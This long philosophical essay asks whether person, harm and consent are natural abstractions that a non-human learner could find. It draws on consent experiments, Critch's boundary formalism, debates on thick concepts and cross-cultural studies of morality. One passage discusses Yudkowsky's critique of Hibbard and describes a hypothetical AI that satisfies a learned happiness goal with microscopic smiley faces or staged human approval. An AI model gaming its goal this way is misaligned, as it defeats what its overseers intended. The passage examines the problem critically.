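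Hacker-Wright can explain part of this difference because he counts the capacity for intentional action among the vital operations of human beings, and forced sterilization interferes with that capacity as well as with fertility. But forced and voluntary sterilizations can leave identical scars, so an observer who examined only the body could not tell which man had agreed.

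## Could a learner find consent without being taught our rules for it?

Only one of the two men with identical scars asked for his operation, and his request made it permissible for the surgeon to do something that would otherwise have wronged him. A learner that had to predict people, or live among them, would have good reason to notice this difference, though it might still disagree with us about which requests count as consent.

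Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, describes consent as something one person gives for a particular act, releasing someone else from a duty not to perform it. Where there is no such duty, consent is unnecessary. You don't need a neighbor's consent to water your own houseplants, and a stranger may take the seat beside you on a bus even if you would rather they didn't. Things other than consent can also make an act permissible. For example, someone may borrow your car without asking if they need to drive a sick child to the hospital.

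A learner with no idea of duty could not fully grasp the concept of consent. It might still recognize whatever releases people from a duty, just as someone who knows no contract law can recognize a signature.

### A state of mind or a signal?

Philosophers disagree about what consent is. Some think it is a state of mind. Keiser reports that Heidi Hurd identifies consent with the intention that the other person perform the act, and that Peter Westen identifies it with acquiescence to the act. Others could say it is behavior, such as nodding or signing a form, and hybrid theories require both. *Permissive consent* argues that the mental and hybrid theories are mistaken, and so is the view that consent is a performance like making a promise.

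Keiser thinks that a person's state of mind and the signal they give each matter separately. Having sex with someone who doesn't want it wrongs them even if they gave a misleading signal, though the person misled may not deserve blame. But running a serious risk of wronging somebody is also wrong, just as firing at random into a crowd is wrong even if every bullet misses. Two people who barely know each other can't judge each other's wishes without some signal, so going ahead without one is wrong even if the other person is willing.

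Larry Alexander, Hurd and Westen think that in the last case the person who took the risk is culpable, and may even deserve punishment, but has not wronged a partner who was willing. Keiser replies that if someone points a partly loaded gun at a woman's head and pulls the trigger, she has a legitimate complaint even if the chamber turns out to be empty.

If Keiser is right, "consent" covers two variables that usually agree, a person's signals and their private willingness. Signals are easy to observe, but willingness may be hard to infer, as in Alice's case. A learner could track both without combining them into one concept. It would need the combined concept mainly to work out whether someone had been wronged.

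### How much is enough?

Saying yes does not always amount to valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes valid consent as requiring sufficient decision-making capacity, information and voluntariness. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* likewise argues that competence and free choice are not enough if the person doesn't understand what they are authorizing. All three conditions come in degrees, so somebody has to decide how much of each is sufficient.

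Consent requires competence. Someone who has drunk one glass of wine is competent to agree to sex and someone who can barely stand is not, but no distinct change in the body marks the point where competence is lost. The threshold also seems to depend on the stakes, since we let a child choose lunch but not whether to have an operation.

How much someone must know in order to consent is even less settled. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers 2020) describes two New York cases. John De Leon tricked a young woman into boarding a ship to Panama by promising her a job as a governess, when he meant to put her to work in a brothel. The court held in 1888 that his lie canceled her consent and that he had kidnapped her. Two years later, a young man boarded a ship to Mexico because someone had promised him railroad work at 35 US dollars a month. The job actually paid one Mexican dollar. This time the court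 called the lie "a shabby trick, but not a crime."

American courts still disagree about which lies invalidate consent. According to Sommers, one federal appeals court rejects any consent to a search that the police obtained by deceit. Another accepts consent to enter when officers pose as civilians, but not when they admit that they are police and lie about what they want.

No US jurisdiction accepts agreement at gunpoint as consent to sex. But in most of them, a man who gets a woman to agree by threatening to reveal a secret has not committed rape.

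Some of these distinctions do have natural breaks. A patient under general anesthetic can't decide anything, and someone dragged into a room hasn't chosen to enter it. A learner could probably recognize these extremes without help. Between them, competence, information and freedom seem to vary smoothly, which supports the earlier doubt about whether consent has a natural boundary.

### What ordinary people count as consent

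Most philosophers and lawyers who write about consent hold that a deliberate lie about something that matters to the decision makes consent invalid. Sommers tested whether ordinary Americans agree. She gave adults online short stories in which one person would refuse a proposal if a certain fact were true, and the other person, knowing this, lied about it. In one, Ellen won't sleep with married men. Frank is married but tells her he isn't, and she agrees to sleep with him. Respondents rated how far she had consented on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

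The average for Ellen was 77. Only 12% of the 100 respondents gave a rating below 50, and the most common answer was 100. The respondents did not excuse Frank, whose behavior scored 85 out of 100 for wrongness. The table shows average ratings for this and other stories. These ratings come from several groups of about 50 to 100 people, so small differences mean little.

| What happened | Consent rating |
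|---|---|
| Police search a home after lying about what they are looking for | 82 |
| A man lies about being married before sex | 77 |
| A seller lies to home buyers about termites | 73 |
| A researcher lies about the purpose of a study | 73 |
| A surgeon lies about whether insurance covers an ankle operation | 67 |
| A man lies about having HIV and infects his partner | 49 |
| A surgeon lies about whether insurance covers a bunion operation | 42 |
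| A man gets a woman to sleep with him by threatening to reveal her secret | 31 |
| A man has sex with his twin brother's girlfriend by impersonating him | 26 |
| A surgeon removes a bunion after the patient has refused | 8 |

Sommers also gave five of the stories about lies to a nationally representative sample. Most people again saw consent in all five, which covered sex, surgery, police searches, research and contracts.

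The threat to reveal a secret is evidence that respondents did not take "consent" to mean only that the person said yes. The threatened woman also agreed, and an earlier group had rated the threat and the lie about marriage as about equally wrong. In another experiment, 151 people rated how consensual sex was after a lie, a threat or heavy drinking, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.5 for the lie, 3.2 for the threat and 3.9 for heavy drinking.

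The respondents also thought a surgeon who lied to get consent deserved less punishment for operating on the bunion. But this evidence is weaker than it looks. When Sommers asked respondents to vote as jurors, 60% said the lying surgeon had committed battery, compared with 69% for the surgeon who ignored a refusal, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The lie about the bunion operation also scored 25 points lower than a very similar lie about the ankle operation. Lay judgments about deception in surgery seem to depend heavily on how the case is described.

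Sommers concludes that most people think lies invalidate consent when they change what the act essentially is, not simply when they concern what matters most to the victim. Sommers told each of 604 people one of several stories, including one about Brett, who volunteers for a medical examination in front of students because he wants to do something useful. In one version, a professor falsely says that the students will learn something new. In the other, he says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears instead. Respondents thought Brett cared more about being useful, but they saw less consent when the lie was about the body part.

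An outside observer might find this easier to learn than the philosophers' view, because it could see which body part the professor examined without knowing what Brett valued. But physical differences can't be the whole explanation, since a twin's body is nearly the same as his brother's, yet his identity mattered enormously to respondents. What an act essentially is also depends on how we describe it. A follow-up, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (Sommers, 2023), used two linguistic tests of how people mentally organize actions. The "by" test predicted which lies people thought would defeat consent, but the test of what someone is "basically doing" did not.

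People's views of competence may be simpler. *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2021) found that people are less likely to accept consent from someone who lacks the capacity to make autonomous decisions. Having the capacity but failing to use it did not make people less likely to accept the consent, even when the resulting choice was irrational and out of character. This should help a learner, since it can observe a person's capacity on many occasions but may have almost no evidence of how well they made a particular decision.

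Sommers's results show that a learner's concept of consent would depend on whom it learned from. A learner that studied ordinary Americans would form a different concept from one that studied consent theorists. The results do not show that the theorists are wrong about consent.

### Opening a boundary

A learner without human teachers might start from the physical fact that living things have an inside and an outside. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023) defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a yard, a computer firewall and a national border. *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, an essay in his series on boundaries, states the definition mathematically.

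Critch divides the whole state of the world at each moment into four parts. V is the inside of the system, which he calls its viscera, and E is the environment. The boundary between them has an active part, A, which the inside mostly controls, and a passive part, P, which the environment mostly controls. For a person, V might include the brain and other organs, A might include the muscles and voice, and P might include the skin, eyes and ears.

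He then measures how far the environment affects the system without going through P. If V′ and A′ are the states of V and A a moment later,

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

This is the number of bits that someone who already knows V, A and P could learn about the system's next state by looking at the environment. Weather that a person sees through a window adds nothing to it, because P already includes what the person sees, but X-rays that pass unnoticed through the skin do add to it. Exfiltration measures leaks in the other direction. Real boundaries always leak a little, so Critch suggests taking the average or maximum over time.

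Critch then adds a decision rule, which takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for V′ and A′. E is not an input to the rule, so the rule can describe the system perfectly only if there is no infiltration. Critch defines a living system as one whose decisions keep it going as a system with a boundary and a decision rule.

These definitions let him distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. Two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working and that rule produces the decision to open, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. This looks a lot like permission, and the description uses only probability and causation, with no mention of rights.

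Critch conjectures that rules for respecting boundaries tend to emerge wherever living systems form groups. Many different systems could recognize a preference stated in terms of information and causation, so they could agree to respect it more easily than a preference peculiar to one species. He calls this speculation, though he thinks "there's a theorem here." His human example is the Belmont Report, which sets out ethical principles for research on people and makes respect for their autonomy a central requirement. Critch sees science as a kind of superhuman institution, and the report as a rule for how it should treat individuals.

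If he is right, something like consent would be a natural abstraction for learners that live among agents. It would also help a distant observer predict which crossings the agents will resist.

### Surgery, persuasion and pollution

In a hypothetical hospital ward, half the patients will have their appendix removed tomorrow. If the surgeon chooses them at random, someone who knows everything about a patient's body and mind still lacks 1 bit of information about whether that patient will have the operation. The surgeon's list supplies that bit, so infiltration is 1 bit, counting only whether the appendix is removed. If the surgeon instead operates on exactly the patients who asked, their own decisions determine who has the operation, so infiltration is 0.

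The measure works well so far, but infiltration is also 0 if the surgeon removes everyone's appendix by force, because the list then has no uncertainty to resolve. It is also 0 if he picks patients by lot and tells them the night before, because their own knowledge then predicts the operation, even though they can't stop it.

The remedy is to ask what would happen if the patient decided differently, much as the experimenter changed the ice to see whether the mouse would adapt. An operation has the patient's permission, in this sense, if it happens when they say yes and would not happen if they said no. This test correctly separates the two men with identical scars. A patient under anesthetic has no working decision rule, so the test must use a decision they made earlier.

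Even for bodies, permission to cross a boundary may not be the right model of every kind of consent. Anderson (2022), in *A Phenomenological Approach to Sexual Consent*, rejects this model for sex and defines sexual consent as "feeling-with" one's partner. If she is right, the boundary model could fit consent to surgery but not sexual consent, which is one of the kinds people argue about most.

Persuasion is harder for the model. A sound argument, an advertisement, a lie and a threat all reach the brain through the eyes and ears, which belong to P. None causes infiltration, so none counts as crossing the boundary improperly. One could count persuasion as a violation when it damages the decision rule instead of just giving it new inputs. That would cover torture that leaves someone unable to think. But a good teacher also changes how students make decisions, and if the rule already describes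 how a person learns, it may also describe how they respond to indoctrination. Persuaders far more skilled than any human would make this problem worse.

Pollution is a hard case because almost everything crosses a person's boundary. Smoke enters the lungs of people who never agreed to breathe it, but so do the smell of a neighbor's cooking and the air that other passengers have just exhaled. We can't tell which of these matter by counting bits. If a factory tosses a coin to decide whether to release a gas, it causes at most 1 bit of infiltration, whether the gas is lethal or just has a faint scent.

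Critch's definition can distinguish the gas from the scent, because only the gas destroys the system's ability to keep making decisions. It gives less guidance about a factory whose smoke causes slightly more asthma attacks in a town. The residents could say that the factory needs their permission to pollute the air. The owner could answer that the factory was there first and the residents chose to move in. To decide whose permission is necessary, we need to know who had a claim to clean air, which we can't learn from the smoke's effects on people's health.

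### Permission without validity

A critic could make the same objection to the whole approach. A boundary model may find permission, but whether the permission is valid depends on what people owed each other beforehand. Suppose that the man who lied about being married and the man who threatened to reveal a secret would each have left the woman alone if she had said no. Both then had permission, if the test is whether a refusal would have stopped them. The standard view is that neither had valid consent, but most of Sommers's respondents thought that the liar had it and the man who made the threat did not.

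Someone who thinks consent is a natural abstraction might try to add validity in equally neutral terms. For deception, a learner could ask what the person would have decided with accurate information, which seems to require no moral assumptions. The patient with the bunion had told her surgeon that she would refuse the operation if she had to pay for it, so by this test the lie changed her decision.

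But people often consent without knowing facts that would have changed their minds. A shopper buys a coat she would not have bought if she had known that the shop next door sold it for half the price. A patient might refuse an operation if he knew how the surgeon voted. Few people would say that the shopper's consent was invalid, or that the surgeon should have disclosed his politics. If only active lies made consent invalid, a patient's consent would be valid even if the surgeon kept quiet about a serious risk. To get the usual answers, we have to know what each person was entitled to be told, which depends on the relationship between the parties and on the rules of medicine and trade.

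Coercion, like harm, is hard to define because it depends on the choice of a default. A threat leaves someone who refuses it worse off than they should be, whereas an offer doesn't. Suppose the doctor and the bystander who had the pill each demand $1,000 for it, using the same words and leaving the patient the same choices. The doctor is extorting money because he has a duty to provide the pill, while the bystander, who has no such duty, is making an offer, though perhaps a greedy one.

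However, one fairly neutral default is what would have happened if the two people had never met. A robber's victim ends up worse off than this whether he hands over his wallet or gets shot, while a shopkeeper's customer can always walk away no worse off. A learner that had never heard of property or crime could make this comparison, at least if it could tell what people want. The result would also match human judgment where people agree most, since courts everywhere in the United States reject agreements made at gunpoint.

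This default fails in the case of the doctor, because a patient who had never met him would not have the pill either. We also can't use it to determine who owns the wallet. If the man with the gun is recovering his own wallet from a thief, the thief ends up worse off than if they had never met, but few people would say the owner needed the thief's consent to take it back. Critch's fences have the same limitation, since a squatter's fence separates a field from its surroundings as well as the owner's would. Some animals may respect possession without any law of property, but a learner that knew only where the fence was could not tell whether to ask the squatter or the owner for permission to cross it.

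## Can an outsider learn where moral words apply?

Calling a signature coerced partly describes how somebody got it and partly criticizes them for it. Philosophers use "thick" for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as cruelty, courage and tact. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate without describing much. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, illustrates the difference with reviews of a film of *Brideshead Revisited*. "Bad" is thin, while "dull" and "perfunctory" are thick because they also describe what was wrong with the film. Valid consent, wrongful injury and "person" in Locke's sense are plausibly thick, but damage to a body is not.

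The main philosophical argument for the parochial view is about thick concepts. Suppose an anthropologist from another planet, who shares none of our concerns, tries to learn the word "tactful" by watching when people use it. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought such words have a descriptive part that could guide an outsider. On this kind of account, an act is tactful if it has certain neutral features, T, and is good because it has them. To be consistent, anyone who praises one act for having T must praise every act that has T. So the anthropologist only needs to find T and can ignore the praise.

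### Nothing visible in common

The philosopher John McDowell argued in a 1981 paper, which Roberts examines, that there may be no T to find. Roberts's examples of tact show why this is plausible. It can be tactful to leave a conversation unnoticed, but also to stay and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting is usually rude, yet it is tactful if it stops the speaker from making an embarrassing mistake.

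McDowell accepted that an act's moral qualities depend on its other qualities, so two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way. Philosophers call this supervenience. As a simplified example, suppose that ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the victim cried out, settle whether an act is cruel. There are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of features, each with one correct verdict, so a complete table of verdicts exists. But the rows marked "cruel" may have nothing in common apart from being cruel. McDowell wrote that however long a list of such acts we draw up in neutral terms, "there may be no way, expressible at the level supervened upon", of grouping just those acts together.

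This idea is now called shapelessness. If it is correct, the anthropologist could coin a neutral term for exactly the cruel acts but might be unable to learn how to apply that term without first mastering "cruel".

The evidence for shapelessness is thin. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it by pointing out that supervenience doesn't rule out shapelessness. Roberts defends the idea's coherence but agrees that neither side has a conclusive argument.

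Väyrynen also points out that shapelessness may not be special to moral words. States of pain in very different bodies may have nothing physical in common except the ability to play the same role. The same is true of orders for shares, as in Dennett's stockbroker example. Both categories are useful for prediction, so this doesn't make them parochial.

The parochial view therefore depends on a stronger claim, that cruel acts have nothing in common even in psychological terms, such as what the agent wanted and what the victim felt. That seems doubtful, since a large share of cruel acts involve enjoying someone's suffering or being indifferent to it. The same claim about valid consent is more plausible, because what a patient is entitled to know depends on the rules of medicine.

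### Learning from examples

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) begins with how neutral information changes our moral judgments. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We then learn that breaking it was the only way to save a life, and decide it was right. When we find out that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again.

They argue that such judgments must follow a pattern, because people learn moral words from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Suppose a child has heard the verdicts on 1,000 rows of the cruelty table. If the table had no pattern, the child could only toss a coin for each of the other 24, and would get them all right about once in 17 million attempts. Real children hear far fewer verdicts and still mostly agree with other people about new acts. So the table has a pattern,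 which an outsider could presumably find too.

Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, discusses a second argument by the same three philosophers. They argue that whether a word applies to something depends on what that thing is like, so something about the nature of right acts must unite them. Tsu finds neither argument compelling and thinks shapelessness is still tenable.

McDowell's defenders can agree that the child learns a pattern, but they deny that the pattern is neutral. According to Roberts, the feature that unites the cases on this view is itself evaluative, so someone who lacks the evaluative concept can't pick them out. McDowell supported this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules, as Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. In Wittgenstein's best-known example, a pupil learns to add two and writes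 the series correctly up to 1,000. He then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. No finite list of examples rules out his interpretation. Other pupils go on as their teachers do because they share their teachers' sense of what counts as going on in the same way. For moral words, that shared sense would include caring about certain things.

Children may well learn this way, but an outsider might have another way. A child's brain somehow turns light and sound into a verdict, and an outsider that understood the brain well enough could reproduce the process without sharing the child's concerns. The learnability argument therefore seems to show that there is a neutral pattern in how people use moral words, but not that the pattern is simple or that anyone could find it by looking only at the acts.

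Roberts describes a compromise based on work by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka. On this kind of analysis, a definite set of neutral features makes acts tactful, but the meaning of "tactful" specifies only their general type, perhaps that they concern other people's feelings. Someone has to make evaluations to determine which specific features they are. An outsider could in principle learn the word from neutral features alone, but in practice would be very unlikely to.

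### Green, grue and poached deer

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a colour word to show how little a set of examples can settle. Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we conclude from these examples that all emeralds are grue, we should expect those first examined after that date to be blue.

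Whether green looks simpler than grue depends on the vocabulary a learner starts with. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to mention the date to define "green". In the cruelty table, about 17 million (2^24) concepts agree with all 1,000 verdicts the child has heard and differ from one another only in the remaining 24.

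David Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others, as green is more natural than grue. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another. *Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023) describes Lewis and Theodore Sider as holding that natural properties divide the world correctly and that theories ought to use them. If cruelty were natural in this sense, a child and an alien might both settle on it because it is more natural than its 17 million rivals.

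The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta doubts that realists can explain why theories should use natural properties. For any set of natural properties, there is a rival set, which he calls "shmatural", related to the first as grue and bleen are to green and blue. Using the rival set has its own "shmvalue", and it is hard to explain why anyone should prefer value to shmvalue. In *Dasgupta's Detonation*, Sider (2022) replies that a proper understanding of objectivity answers the challenge.

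A learner that expects emeralds first examined after a certain date to be blue will find out that it is wrong when it examines them, whatever anyone thinks about naturalness. But if it applies "cruel" to different acts than we do, it will make mistakes only in predicting people who use the word as we do, not in predicting the physical world.

A concept can also be easy to learn without being natural. Where the hunting season ends on 30 November, a deer shot that afternoon is legal game, and an identical deer shot in the same wood the next morning is poached. "Poached" depends on a date, much as "grue" does, and on which side of a county line the hunter stood. Hunters still learn to use the word without trouble. An outsider could learn the pattern immediately by reading the hunting regulations, but would never find it by dissecting deer, even thousands of them. Moral words may depend on rules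 in a similar way, though most of those rules are unwritten.

If moral words are easier to describe in terms of human concerns, an outsider would do best to learn about people before learning the words. As an invented example, suppose a model of human concerns takes 10,000 bits to describe, and each moral word takes another 50 bits given that model. Without the model, the outsider has to memorize a 1,024-bit table for each word. Learning the model first takes fewer bits in total if there are at least 11 words to learn.

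| Moral words to learn | Bits, memorizing a table for each | Bits, modelling human concerns first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10,050 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 10,500 |
| 11 | 11,264 | 10,550 |
| 100 | 102,400 | 15,000 |

The model takes up more memory than it saves if a learner needs only one moral word, but it saves a great deal if the learner needs a hundred. Children may find moral words easy to learn because they already have most of the model. So an outsider could learn the whole moral vocabulary even if the shapelessness argument is correct that a single moral word, studied alone, seems to cover an arbitrary list of cases.

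### Why people agree

Even if every learner came to use the same moral words, we would still need to explain why. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams contrasted agreement in science with agreement in ethics. When scientists converge on an answer, we can hope that the best explanation is partly that the answer is true. Laboratories that measure the charge of the electron by different methods get the same number because electrons have that charge. Williams thought we could not coherently hope for this in ethics. People might converge on one ethical outlook, but the way things are would not have guided them to it. One society might have conquered another, for example, or both might have needed similar rules to trade.

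Williams allowed that people can know things by using thick concepts. Members of a close-knit society might know that an act was treacherous, and they could correct each other's mistakes. But only people who use the concept can give the explanation that everyone called the act treacherous because it was. He thought that science aims at a description of the world that depends as little as possible on the peculiarities of the observers, and that "treacherous" would not appear in it.

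Much the same contrast separates natural abstractions from merely convergent ones, but the two explanations can overlap when the subject is agents. If Critch is right that rules for respecting boundaries tend to emerge wherever living systems form groups, then societies that never met could arrive at the idea of permission because of facts about how groups survive. Their agreement would resemble agreement about electrons more than a shared fashion does. It would reflect the fact that such rules work, but Williams could still deny that it reflects any fact about what people ought to do.

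### Predicting a verdict and giving one

An atheist may know which jokes a congregation will call blasphemous without believing that any joke is blasphemous. She can predict how believers use the concept, but she doesn't use it herself. Much of the dispute about outsiders depends on whether a philosopher means the ability to predict how others use a concept or the ability to use it oneself.

Williams thought an outsider could acquire the first. He thought an insightful observer could learn to anticipate how a community uses an evaluative concept without holding the community's values. The observer would have to use imagination to understand why the distinction matters to the community, because treating the concept as a strange way of sorting neutral facts would not be enough. This is roughly what the outsider in the table does by modelling human concerns first. Williams also took seriously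 the opposing idea that nobody can pick up an evaluative concept without sharing the interest behind it. Roberts mentions that Williams first heard this idea from Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot at a seminar in the 1950s.

Predicting how insiders will apply a moral word and applying it oneself give different results when insiders are mistaken or divided. If a town wrongly believes that a nurse poisoned her patient, a good predictor will forecast that people will call her cruel, but someone who uses the concept and knows the facts will say that she wasn't. If 60 of 100 jurors would say that a threat made a contract invalid, the best forecast for a juror chosen at random is a 60% chance of saying so, but a judge applying the concept has to decide whether the threat made the contract invalid.

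New kinds of cases cause more trouble. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky criticized a 2001 proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then make this learned category the basic goal of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a machine with this goal might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would certainly not mistake these for people.

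Yudkowsky responded that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone else would want. A machine could detect every difference between a molecular smiley face and a smiling child and still classify both as smiles. People reject the molecular version at once, but only because they are thinking of what they want the machine to do. If they were sorting paintings, they might agree that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint.

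He made a similar point about Terri Schiavo. A machine could not learn from photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not affect how anyone labeled the photographs.

One reply is that a learner can go beyond labelled photographs and study the process in people's heads that Yudkowsky himself says produces the labels. People have left long records of how they argue about unfamiliar cases, and a learner that modelled these people could predict what they would say about a molecular smiley face. Language models learned largely from such records, and they now apply moral words to many new cases much as people do. On this view, modelling humans is enough, whether or not "cruel" or "smile" is natural in Lewis's sense.

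A reader's comment on Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* partly supports this reply. The reader doubted that understanding language must involve finding natural categories, but was unwilling to assume that an AI would learn language merely as a tool for prediction.

The reply is convincing as an account of prediction, but less so when someone wants the learner to apply the concept, because people's verdicts also depend on how they are asked. Hibbard later suggested that human expressions of agreement should help to define happiness. Yudkowsky answered that a machine might then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. A more ordinary problem is that persuasion can change what people say. The learner could instead predict what people would conclude if they were well informed and had time to think.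 But somebody then has to decide which people to include, how long they should think and which kinds of persuasion to allow, and the learner can use an accurate model of humans only to predict what would follow from each decision.

Dasgupta holds that people have to choose their ethical concepts. Suppose that two communities apply "good" to different things, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Sharon Street. Timothy Williamson has suggested that one community may be talking about a more natural property than the other, which might seem to remove the need to choose. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) accepts Williamson's suggestion but argues that the real problem is deciding what to do, which people still face even when they know which word picks out the more natural property.

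Sommers's respondents and the philosophers who write about consent are a bit like two such communities. A learner could predict perfectly how both groups use "consent", and might even discover that one uses it for a more natural property, but a judge would still have to decide whether the police may search a home after lying to the owner about what they are looking for.

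## Do human cultures and periods share these categories?

Human disagreement about these categories would be stronger evidence against their being natural abstractions than human agreement would be for it. People may agree only because they all have human bodies, long childhoods and a need for each other's help.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose a category that every capable mind would form has a 95% chance of turning up in every human culture, and a category that depends on human biology has a 60% chance. For someone who starts with even odds between the two, the probability that all minds would form the category becomes

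0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61% if every culture has it

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 11% if some culture lacks it

It is hard to show that a culture lacks a category, however, because people can share a concept and still disagree about how to apply it. Two neighbors who quarrel over a field both have the concept of ownership. Similarly, two societies may both have the concept of harm but disagree about which acts are harmful, whose harm matters or which excuses are good.

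### Words for people and their minds

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has looked for meanings that every language can express directly. Her short list includes "someone" and "bad", but few of the words English speakers use to discuss morality. In her view, "fair", for example, has no exact equivalent in most languages.

"Harm" is not on the list, but a speaker could come close by saying that something bad happened to someone because of what someone else did. Speakers of a language without a word for harm may therefore still be able to describe it. But "bad" may not be a specifically moral word, since it applies to fish and weather as well as to cruelty.

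Peeters (2019) reports in *Heart- and Soul-Like Constructs across Languages, Cultures, and Epochs* that all languages seem to have separate words for "someone" and "body", but that ideas about what else makes up a human being vary. English speakers talk about the mind, while speakers of Japanese, Thai or Longgu, an Oceanic language, divide a human being into different parts. So everyone can apparently tell people from things, but that doesn't require the moral concept of a person. A slave owner could say that someone had run away without accepting that they had any rights.

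People also seem to agree about part of what minds do. In a study described in UMass Amherst's *How Concepts of ‘Mental Life’ Vary Across a Range of Cultures*, the anthropologist Felicity Aulino and an international team asked 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu whether beetles, for example, get hungry, remember things or feel love. The team then looked at which answers went together. In all five countries, among both adults and children, cognitive abilities such as memory formed one group and bodily sensations such as hunger formed another. Social and emotional abilities went with the body in some places, with the mind in others, and formed a third group elsewhere.

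That difference could affect judgments of harm. Someone who groups grief with hunger may expect it in any animal that eats, while someone who groups it with planning may expect it only in intelligent animals. They might then disagree about whether taking a calf away harms the cow, even though both have the concept of harm.

### Behavior that every society praises

The largest of these comparisons covers 60 societies. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living together. They therefore predict that people will approve of each solution wherever the problem arises. They searched archived ethnographies of these societies, which other researchers had chosen to limit the chance that one had borrowed its customs from another. They found 3,460 relevant paragraphs, and coders recorded whether each presented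 any of seven kinds of cooperation as morally good or bad.

Of 962 such judgments, 961 were positive. In the exception, the Chuuk of the Pacific admired open theft as a display of dominance, though according to seven other paragraphs they valued respect for property. The table also shows how well the coders agreed before discussing their differences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

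| Behavior | Societies with evidence of approval, out of 60 | Initial agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 0.75 |
| Helping kin | 47 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 0.47 |
| Returning favors and injuries | 43 | 0.66 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 0.56 |
| Being brave | 32 | 0.65 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 9 | 0.14 |

The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, partly because just mentioning "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as approval. Also, two of the researchers, who knew what they hoped to find, coded all the paragraphs first, and the independent coder saw only the 1,426 they had selected. Still, the coders never disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval or disapproval, and an ethnographer would probably have noticed a society that despised loyalty to kin.

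None of the seven behaviors is a direct test of person, harm or consent. Respect for property comes closest to consent, because the coders' instructions included not trespassing and not using other people's things without permission. The idea that an owner's permission matters may therefore be very widespread. But the same heading covered theft and damage, so the count of 54 societies doesn't show how many had rules about permission. Permission to use someone's property is also very different from permission to touch their body.

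Societies can respect property and still disagree sharply about persons. Curry and colleagues noted considerable variation in who could own what, and in some societies people could own each other. Two societies could therefore share the rule against taking what belongs to someone else but disagree about which human beings were owners and which were property.

Curry and colleagues did not code for harm. In a comment printed with their paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom guessed that anyone who punched a stranger in the face would have a lot to answer for in any community. He suggested that hitting people might be closer to the core of morality than bravery or property. Curry and colleagues replied that harm is not a basic moral violation. They expect people to judge violence by its effect on cooperation, condemning battery, approving of punishment and self-defense, and treating some fights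 over mates as neutral. Both sides can accept that everyone recognizes damage to a body, but they disagree about whether people also have a basic category for damage that is wrong.

Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, gave the example of bans on selling one's own kidney, which stop a deal that both buyer and seller want. People who support these bans may fully understand consent but deny that it is enough to justify the sale.

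### Accidents and excuses

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested how a person's intentions affect moral judgments of what he did. They read short stories to 322 people in Los Angeles, a rural Ukrainian community and eight small-scale societies of hunters, herders and farmers. In the stories, a man hits someone, poisons a village well, takes another person's bag or breaks a food taboo. Some participants heard that he did it on purpose or had a motive, and others heard that it was an accident or that he had a reason not to do it. Participants then rated how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and what people would think of him.

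Across all ten societies, intent multiplied the odds of a judgment one point harsher on a five-point scale by about 5. The factor was highest for theft, at 20. It was 7 for the poisoned well and 1.5 for the food taboo, though the food taboo effect could be due to chance.

Societies differed widely around this average. Intent had the most influence in Los Angeles and Ukraine, but no significant overall effect among Himba herders in Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Even for the poisoned well, intent made little or no difference to the Himba, the Yasawans or the Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania.

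In a second set of stories, a man deliberately strikes another person, but his reason varies. Participants in virtually every society judged him much less harshly if he was defending himself, or needed to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were good excuses in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. No society judged him less harshly for sincerely believing in hitting weak people to toughen them up.

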